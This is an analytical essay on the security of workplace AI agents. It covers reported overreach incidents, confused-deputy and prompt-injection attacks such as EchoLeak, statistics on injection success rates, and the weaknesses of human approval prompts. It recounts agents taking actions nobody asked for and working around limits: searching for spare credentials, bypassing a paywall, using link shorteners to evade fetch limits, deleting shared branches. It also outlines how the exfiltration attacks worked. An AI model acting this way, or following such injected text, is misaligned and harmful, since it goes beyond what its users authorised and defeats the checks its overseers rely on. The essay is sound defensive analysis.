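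Prompt injection needs an attacker and is the subject of the next section. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it didn't currently see misaligned models in practice. In a later assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises, it used the word more broadly, calling its models' offensive actions misaligned even though the models kept to their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop the task. One model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Still, a model that does harm to finish its assigned work looks a lot like an overeager one, so the boundary between misaligned and overeager models is blurry.

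*Overreach* is an action that the permissions allow but the task authority does not, taken without an attacker's involvement. Overeagerness and honest mistakes can both cause it. If Alice asks for a list of invoices that disagree with the ledger, and the agent finds a $180 difference and posts a correction, it has been overeager. If she asks it to reorganise her old invoices and it moves files in a folder that she shares with the auditors, it may have assumed the folder was hers alone. A clear label on the folder might have prevented this mistake, but labelling would not have prevented the ledger correction, because the agent had the right entry and only lacked authority to change it.

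An error in the list itself would be a mistake without overreach, since Alice did ask for a list.

### Cases from Anthropic's log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and attributes several entries to overeagerness. In one, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. It is harder to say whether an account with narrower permissions, like one a careful administrator gives a service, would have prevented such cases.

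In one case, an employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a program's code, which programmers keep on their own machines and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the employee may have meant only the local ones. An account without permission to delete branches on the server would have prevented this. But if the employee had wanted the shared branches deleted, the agent's account would have needed that permission, and "old" would still have been undefined. Someone writing a conventional clean-up script has to define it, for example as branches merged more than 90 days ago.

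Vague requests also make it harder for software to check the agent. In a test on 52 real overeager actions, Anthropic's automatic check let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. An employee who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of the shared code.

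In another case, an agent ran into a login error and began searching for other access tokens in configuration files and environment variables, where programs often keep their settings. A program like the nightly import would normally record the error and stop. A narrow account wouldn't have prevented the search and might even have made it more likely, because the agent would be refused access more often. As with the orphaned credentials that NIST warns about, the remedy is a sandbox containing only the agent's own credentials.

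Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and the automatic check caught the mismatch. The task required permission to assign roles, and an account that can assign any role can grant complete control. Claude could not have made this error with an account that could assign only the billing role.

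The two Anthropic posts describe five more cases:

| The work | What the agent did or tried to do | Would a narrow account have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my job" | Tried to delete the job with the most similar name | Yes, if the account could cancel only that employee's jobs, unless several of them had similar names |
| Debugging a script | Prepared to share the script through an outside code-sharing service | Yes, if the account had no outside destinations |
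| Releasing software | Retried with an option that skipped a failed safety check | Only if skipping the check required a separate permission |
| Uploading a report to an internal drive | Turned to a public code-sharing site when the upload failed | Yes, if the account could write only to the internal drive |
| A long session on a computing cluster | Tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and delete running training jobs | Yes, if the account could stop only what the agent had started |

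So an account with narrow permissions would have helped in most of these cases, but only if an administrator had guessed beforehand what the employee would need.

InfoQ (2026) quotes Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the access-management company Teleport, who blames the access that companies give to AI rather than the AI itself. Teleport's research found that using static credentials for AI correlates with a 20% higher incident rate, but companies that are careless with credentials may be careless in other ways. The credential search counts against Kontsevoy's view, at least in its simple form, because a company could give an agent the right access and still have a problem if the agent found a stray password.

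### Harm through another person's permissions

An agent can also cause harm while using very little access of its own. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information reported, based on internal messages and an incident report, that the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and when an employee followed it, Meta staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to view.

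Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), or more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled".

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton also told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, as a human could have done. The answer carried a disclaimer that it came from a bot, and the employee acknowledged this in the thread. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks.

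This defence is partly fair. People often post bad advice on company forums, and whoever changes a system's access settings should check the advice first. The Verge replies that a person might have tested the answer before sharing it. A person would also have decided to share it, whereas this engineer had asked only for an analysis, so the agent's post would have been overreach even if the advice had been correct.

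Removing the agent's right to post would have prevented that overreach but might not have prevented the exposure, because the engineer could have read the same answer, believed it and pasted it into the forum. The Verge notes that it isn't clear whether the engineer had planned to post the answer.

The incident also shows a weakness in the idea of a maximum completed effect, which covers only what an agent can do before the next independent decision. An employee made a decision before any data became visible, so by this measure the most the agent could do by itself was post a wrong answer on a forum. But the employee relied on the agent's text, so the decision was independent only in the sense that someone else made it. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output.

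Alice's agent could do something similar by email. Suppose her colleague Ben can change suppliers' bank details and she can't. If the agent misreads an invoice and emails Ben from Alice's address to say that a supplier has a new account number, he may well update it. A list of the agent's permissions wouldn't show that it could cause that change. The import can also mislead Ben by adding a wrong number to its table, but it can't write him a persuasive message from someone he knows.

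A month before the forum incident, another Meta employee asked an agent from the open-source platform OpenClaw to sort through her inbox, and it deleted emails without permission. A token that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have prevented the deletions.

### Actions on other organisations' websites

The permissions in a company's directory also don't cover most of what an agent can do on the open web, where a great many forms and pages accept requests from anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude:

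- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The agent that searched for other tokens after a login error fits that description.

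In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the site's tip form to indicate that it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

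This case is hard to classify as exceeding a request, because the model was supposed to invent its own tasks. No one had asked for a police tip, but the assignment didn't exclude forms that real people would read. A person given the same odd assignment would almost certainly have skipped that page.

A later disclosure is closer to ordinary office work. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) relays press reports that Anthropic was using Claude on an internal statistics project that drew on public data. Georgia charges for some of its aggregate vote counts. An old version of the state agency's website issued access tokens to visitors, and Claude requested one and used it to get the figures. Anthropic said that nobody had asked Claude to do this, and that Claude had not accessed individual voter records or changed any votes.

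The website issued the token, so its software permitted the request, but the state hadn't agreed to give the data away, and whoever ran the project hadn't asked Claude to find a way round the fee. Restricting the employee's permissions inside the company would have made no difference. A list of approved websites might have prevented this if it had left this one out, but anyone writing the list for a statistics project would have had good reason to include it.

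An agent can also get around an outside limit by using a link shortener, because a short link redirects to a different address. If a tool checks only the address it receives and then follows the redirect, the agent can reach a page that the tool would otherwise have refused, so the limit has to apply to the final destination.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal tests, which found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside resources. The review did find that models had used gaps in sandboxes that people had misconfigured, though without compromising any outside system. An employee might go years without noticing such a gap.

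Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That is a sensible way to protect outsiders during a test, but a company can't do the same if its agent has to look up suppliers online.

### What the cases can't show about frequency

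Anthropic chose its examples to explain a safety feature, and journalists reported the Meta incident because it was serious. These selected cases show how agents overreach but not how often, because nobody has published the number of comparable tasks that went well.

Surveys don't show how often agents do more than they were asked. ITPro cites research by SailPoint, an identity-security vendor, in which 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems, but one such event in a million tasks would be enough for a respondent to say yes. Anthropic's review of Claude Code looked only at sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3%.

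*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026. The monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In a separate test on coding work, where the testers wrote the start of the model's output, the same model behaved destructively 18–25% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and the test was presumably meant to provoke the behaviour, so neither is a good estimate for an accounts-payable office.

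Even a low rate per response can add up, because an agent produces many responses in one task. If the rate were 0.01%, each task took 200 responses, and the responses were independent, the chance of at least one circumvention in a task would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. At ten tasks a day, Alice's agent would get around a restriction roughly once a week. The measured rate was below 0.01%, so this estimate is high for that model. The responses also aren't independent, because an agent that has just met a refusal is more likely to try a workaround than one whose work is going smoothly. The incidents would therefore tend to cluster in the tasks where someone had set a limit.

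## When someone else steers the agent

An agent can overreach without an attacker, but someone else can also deliberately steer it into doing harm, even if they have little or no access to the company's systems. Security engineers were studying this problem, known as the confused deputy, long before language models. It is also the problem behind the assistant that summarised payroll files for Alice.

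### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare about eleven years earlier. Tymshare sold time on shared computers, and its customers used a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named.

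The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The user had no right to overwrite it, but the compiler's licence covered it, so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the records.

Checking the caller's identity would not have helped. The request came from the real compiler, which had the right to write in that directory, and the user was entitled to run it. The operating system had no information about whose authority the compiler was using for this write. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it has no way to keep their authority separate.

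Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. The engineers then added a system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using, and soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities. The rule for opening a file had fourteen logical operators the last time Hardy wrote it down.

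Hardy's solution is a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, so they couldn't trick the compiler into writing there.

A task token does something similar for Alice's agent, because she hands over only the right to one supplier's messages and ledger entries. This prevents the payroll leak. But the user of Hardy's compiler could only choose a file name, since the code fixed what the compiler would do with it, whereas text can also influence which action an agent takes. The intersection *A* ∩ *G* ∩ *T* accounts for Alice, the agent and the task, but it has no term for the supplier who wrote the email that the agent is reading. An outsider's text can therefore still direct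 any action that falls within the intersection.

### From a supplier's email to a leaked price list

Prompt injection works because the harness gives the model Alice's request and the supplier's email as parts of one long text. Developers train models to prioritize a user's instructions over instructions in a document, but the model learns this as a tendency, which is weaker than a rule that other software enforces.

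Suppose an attacker sends Alice a message that looks like a supplier's query about an invoice but contains text aimed at her agent. The agent runs in her session, so it has all her permissions.

| Step | What happens | What the company's systems can check |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The email arrives in Alice's mailbox | Whether the sender's domain is genuine and the attachments contain known malware |
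| Reading | Alice asks for an invoice comparison, and the agent opens the email | Whether Alice may read her own mail |
| Planning | The model's next step follows the planted text | Nothing, since no system has received a request yet |
| First request | The agent opens a confidential price list | Whether Alice may open it |
| Second request | The agent emails the list to an outside address | Whether Alice may send email |
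| Effect | A competitor has the list | Nothing unusual, since the logs contain permitted reads and one sent message |

Every access check in the table gives the correct answer. The harmful change happens during planning, and nothing in the request that reaches the file store shows that the idea for it came from an email. The attacker needed Alice's email address but no password.

The nightly import reads the same email. Its parser looks for an invoice number, a date and an amount, and adds them as a row in a table. An attacker can get a false invoice into the table this way, but a developer decided that the import only adds rows, and no email can change that. Even if a bug in the parser let an attacker take over the program, its account could still write only to that table. One risk remains if the import copies free text into a description column, because Alice's agent might later read that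 column, and the attacker's text would then reach a model.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security demonstrated this kind of attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's own mail and files. They called it EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send the employee an email, which she didn't need to open. When she later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email together with internal documents. Text in the email led Copilot to put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. Her browser then sent out the data when it tried to load the image.

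Microsoft had several defences along this path. A filter looked for injected instructions, Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and a browser policy allowed images only from approved domains. The researchers found a way past each of them. They got around the browser policy by using a Microsoft service on an approved domain that would fetch outside addresses on request.

The attack only required Copilot to read documents and display a picture. Copilot didn't send an email or use any tool that an administrator would have classed as outbound.

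Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the researchers published in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. The fix closed this route, but Copilot still reads outsiders' emails alongside internal documents, because that is a large part of what customers want it to do.

### How often injections succeed

Models have become much harder to redirect since then. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios against Claude Code and against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It repeated each scenario ten times, making 720 attempts per configuration. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen credentials. Anthropic commissioned the tests and published these results:

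| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode (the 0.09% figure), so the automatic check had almost nothing left to catch. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist attacks, but rather weak evidence of how well the check works. For Codex, Auto-review cut the attack success rate by more than two-thirds.

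Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, so none of the tested models faced attacks tuned to its own weaknesses, which a determined attacker would use. It's hard to say which company this favoured. Attacks developed on one Claude model might transfer better to its successors than to GPT-5.6 Sol, or Anthropic might already have trained those successors to resist similar attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests by the security company Gray Swan and advises caution in comparing models, partly because Gray Swan's automated attacker was trained against Claude models.

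The tests also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. The zero successes in 720 attempts are weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts would provide, because each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times and runs of the same scenario have a lot in common. If each scenario counts once, zero successes out of 72 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with success in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

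Willison (2026), a developer who often writes about prompt injection, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, he relayed a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that he had beaten auto mode 80% of the time. Willison then added a correction that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions.

Independent results from October suggest a different weakness. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested *near-target* injections, whose goal stays close to the user's task. In one banking example, the user asks the agent to set up a recurring payment. A conventional test would try to make the agent change the user's password, while a near-target injection tries to make it set up the payment with a slightly different amount or date. The figures below give the share of cases in which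 at least one of three attempts worked, on two existing sets of agent tasks.

| Model and task set | Unrelated goal | Incorrect version of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, AgentDojo | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, AgentDyn | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AgentDojo | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AgentDyn | 2.1% | 32.0% |

Gong and colleagues ran the agents without additional defences, with GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning turned off and Opus 5's set to low. The program that wrote the near-target attacks also had the correct answer to work from, which few real attackers would have. The two columns also use different measures of success. A matching tool call counted as success for the near-target attacks, while the unrelated goals required a change in the test environment. The gap may therefore be smaller in a well-defended product.

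Some of these errors, such as a payment made a day late, would hardly matter. But an invoice fraudster wants a payment that is only slightly wrong. If the agent pays a plausible sum to an account whose number differs from the supplier's by a few digits, it has still taken the kind of action Alice asked for. A check that compares actions with her request could easily let the payment through, and so could a token limited to the task.

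Paperwork may also be a harder setting than code. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in synthetic compliance documents, and attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average. Four types of attack on it succeeded at most 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have succeeded much more often.

Attacks can do damage even when they fail. In *INFUSE* (2026), another set of injection tests, the evaluators judged only 8.4% of attacked runs on the older Claude Haiku 4.5 to be compromised. But the share of tasks that the model completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained injections. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt an accounts office.

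Email is also cheap to send in bulk, so an attacker who doesn't much mind which company they compromise can target many. Suppose they sent one injection to each of 1,000 companies, and each injection had an independent 0.09% chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%.

### Requests from colleagues

A colleague can steer the agent just by asking, whereas an outsider has to disguise an instruction as ordinary correspondence. Suppose Ben, who can open only 500 of the shared files, wants to know what is in a contract he can't open. He asks Alice's agent in the finance team's chat channel, and the agent opens the contract with Alice's access and sends him a summary. If the 40,000 files Alice can open include all of Ben's 500, he can get at another 39,500 this way. He may mean no harm, and may well assume that the agent would refuse if the contract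 were off limits.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents treat people other than their owners. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse a small group of agents built with OpenClaw. The agents had email accounts, a place on a shared chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look openly harmful. One researcher claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent sent him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails.

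In another test, an agent refused a direct request for the social security number in its owner's mail. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it unredacted, including the number, bank account and medical details. The second request didn't mention anything secret, so a filter for suspicious wording would probably have missed it.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. The software was at an early stage, and both disclosures came from agents running Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since replaced. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was more careful. It refused another researcher's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but it disclosed the owner's private email address during the exchange.

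Verifying that a message comes from Ben isn't enough, because the agent would still be using Alice's permissions. The harness could obtain a token for Ben whenever he makes a request, and limit the answer to what both he and Alice may open. That works in a chat channel where everyone has signed in, but less well when Ben's request is in the body of an email that Alice has told her agent to deal with, because the harness then has only one user, Alice.

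The limit would also block a lot of harmless help. If Ben asks when a supplier will be paid and the date is in a file he can't open, Alice would tell him. Employees share details like this all the time, using their judgement about who needs what, and no permission system records that judgement. The company could have the agent draft a reply for Alice to send, which would leave the decision to her but take up some of her time.

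Colleagues can also write the task itself. Programmers often assign work to coding agents through *issues*, written descriptions of a bug or a wanted feature. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises tests by Singh, Yang and Chen on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. Over 4,176 runs, 66.5% of malicious issues got past every guardrail. This is far above the rates that Trajectory Labs found, probably in part because a malicious issue is itself the user's request and so doesn't conflict with it. A check that compares the agent's actions with its assignment will find no mismatch.

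### The Binance theft

An attacker who has taken over an employee's computer can give her agent instructions as if he were her. Something like this may have happened at Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange that lost about $6.3 billion to hackers in October 2026.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's incident report. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who the engineer worked with. In September they invited another engineer to interview at a fake company and sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used the compromised computer "together with an internal AI tool" to gain control of systems used by two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to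 run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the hack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Segal said the other steps were conventional and included reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

Constantin doesn't say whose access the AI tool held, which makes the case hard to classify. If the tool used the second engineer's own access, it may have saved the attackers time without giving them anything the engineer couldn't already reach. If it ran on a service account with access to other developers' systems, it was a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler. The move from one engineer's computer to systems used by two others fits a service account slightly better, but the engineer might have had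 that access too. The theft is therefore weak evidence about delegated agents in particular.

The speed of the theft is better documented. The attackers emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the attackers were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance was trying to lock down its systems. A limit that depends on someone noticing the theft would have come too late to protect those first wallets.

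### Limits outside the agent

An *independent boundary* is a limit that something outside the agent enforces, so it holds even if the agent is mistaken or manipulated. OpenAI recommends tracing the path from untrusted text to a serious effect and finding the boundary that would stop it, preferably one close to the effect. Its example is a coding agent that reads planted instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose code but can't merge it. An attacker could still waste the agent's time or get it to propose something harmful.

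Having a second model review the agent's actions is a weaker protection, since that model can also misjudge what it reads. OpenAI's guide says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

For Alice's agent, the company could choose among several boundaries, each of which takes away something she might want:

| Boundary | What it blocks | What can still happen | What Alice loses |
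|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system pays only bank accounts that a person has verified | Payment to an attacker's account | Overpayment of a real supplier | Quick payment to new or changed accounts |
| The mail server lets the agent write only to listed contacts | Sending files to a stranger | Sending files to a listed supplier who planted the text | Automatic replies to new enquiries |
| The network blocks all but approved web addresses | Most leaks through web requests | A leak through an approved service, as in EchoLeak | Research on the open web |
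| The token is read-only and covers one task | Payments, edits and unrelated files | A wrong answer to Alice's question | Corrections and follow-up work without a new grant |
| The harness fixes the plan before the agent reads any email | New steps that an email suggests | False figures in a step the plan already contains | Tasks whose steps depend on what the email says |

The first boundary fails if an email from the agent persuades Ben to change a supplier's bank details. To prevent this, the company would need Ben to confirm each change by calling the supplier on a number already on file. A supplier that really has changed banks might then wait a few days for its money, which most would accept.

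CaMeL is a defence that fixes the plan first. Gong and colleagues describe it as separating trusted control flow from untrusted data. It also uses capabilities, as Hardy proposed, to restrict where each piece of data can go. In tests that its designers published in 2025, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without it. That loss is modest, but its size depends heavily on the work. It would be small for Alice's invoice comparison, where the steps are much the same each time. But if she asked the agent to "deal with whatever this supplier needs", it couldn't plan anything useful until it had read the email.

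Willison endorses Rehberger's advice to sandbox agents that run code and restrict their network access. An employee may find such an agent annoying, because it will keep failing to reach things that she can open herself. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. Alice could, for instance, copy the supplier's emails into a personal AI account, where none of the company's boundaries apply.

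Suppose the company gives the agent a read-only token for this supplier's messages, ledger entries and 40 purchase orders, and no way to send anything out. A successful injection can then do little except falsify the list that Alice reads. The supplier might have raised a price from $4,000 to $4,400 and planted text that makes the agent leave this invoice off the list of discrepancies. Alice would see no problem and pay the invoice. To catch this, the payment system could hold any invoice that differs from its purchase order, using a fixed rule that no email can alter. The rule would also hold invoices with legitimate price changes, and somebody would have to look at each of those.

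## What the employee's approval can and cannot catch

If the payment system holds the $4,400 invoice, Alice will often be the one who has to decide whether to pay it. Many agent products ask employees for decisions like this all day, pausing before an action until the employee allows or refuses it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this approval step the most common safeguard for agents.

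### Three uses of an approval

Companies use the same click for three purposes, and each requires something different of Alice:

- *Stopping a bad action.* Alice has to notice the problem. For that she needs to know what the action will do, and she needs the time and attention to think about it.
- *Widening the task authority.* If she asked for a comparison and the agent now wants to correct the ledger, her approval makes the correction part of the task. She has to realise that this is something new, and she must have the right to allow it.
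- *Proving consent.* An auditor may later cite the approval as evidence that Alice agreed to a payment. She must have made the decision herself, knowing what she was agreeing to.

If Alice clicks "approve" without reading the request, she won't stop a bad action, but the record will still look like consent. Even if she reads carefully, she may approve something she has no authority to allow, such as a new supplier that clerks may not take on alone. An agent that controls her browser may also be able to press the button itself, so the approval should come through a channel the agent can't use, such as an app on her phone.

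The scope of an approval is also easy to misjudge. Allowing one $180 correction doesn't authorise the next. Many products offer an "always allow" button, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises for silently widening what the user trusts the agent to do.

People often approve an agent's requests to go beyond the task they assigned. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of the overreach. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and twelve let it read their private messages.

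Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since a traveller might be glad of the phone call. The participants were deciding about their own imaginary money and messages, so they were entitled to approve the additions. Alice would be using her employer's money to extend a task, and even a helpful addition may need someone else's agreement.

### Anthropic's study of dangerous commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published a large test of whether people stop bad actions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if they did.

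Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
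|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Willison pointed out that the check still let 11% of the commands through. Having a person review the commands after the check would have helped very little, because testers refused only 6 of the 116 that got through. At their overall refusal rate they would have refused about 16, so the commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too.

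The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to an accounts office. Anthropic sells the automatic check and published the study to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and someone who could lose her own files would probably look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

The decline over a session also calls for some caution. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than tracking the same person as they tire. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, which might account for part of the drop.

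The gap is still very large. If people at their own jobs caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 54%. I think the study is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands mixed in with many routine ones. It is much weaker evidence that an automatic check would do well on invoices, because Anthropic tested the check on coding commands.

### What users do with the prompts

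According to Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules that allow certain commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

The 97% approval rate is worrying mainly because people in the experiment also approved most of the dangerous requests. The rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

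Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, the rate of serious, unrequested harm was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% under the automatic check. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The flagged sessions were not a random sample, they came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference the check caused.

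Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The results may apply less to these reviews, because someone who reviews one important change a week can probably give it more attention than someone answering their sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even if Alice reads a prompt carefully, it may not contain the information she needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a user who approves a command to run a setup script also approves whatever is inside the script.

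Hossain and colleagues studied a harder version of this problem, using an example close to Alice's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

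They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt contained:

| The prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
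| The same facts, arranged to state the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but with 20 people per group the result is also compatible with no effect. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. That prompt's statement of the combined effect had to come from a trusted record of the agent's actions, because if the agent wrote it, an email that had misled the agent could also mislead Alice.

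These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that the volunteers had only twelve requests to judge and half were bad, so they soon had cause to be suspicious. Alice might see one bad request in a month, so her results would probably be closer to the testers'.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, sixty decisions would take Alice over half an hour a day, about twice as long as with the short description, and she might well start skimming.

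### Fewer, larger decisions

NIST warns of *consent fatigue*, in which an agent asks for approval so often that people get used to clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack on login systems in which criminals send a victim repeated sign-in notifications until the victim approves one. NIST adds that reflexive approval undermines the accountability and non-repudiation that companies want from approvals. An approval given out of habit is therefore weaker proof of consent, as well as less likely to stop a harmful action.

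*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It contrasts a system that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, where a malicious request could easily go unnoticed among the routine ones. Its results come from modelling, not tests on people, but Anthropic's session data fits the idea.

A company can reduce approval requests by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, though it works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. The company can also have people approve a whole plan instead of each step. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce fatigue.

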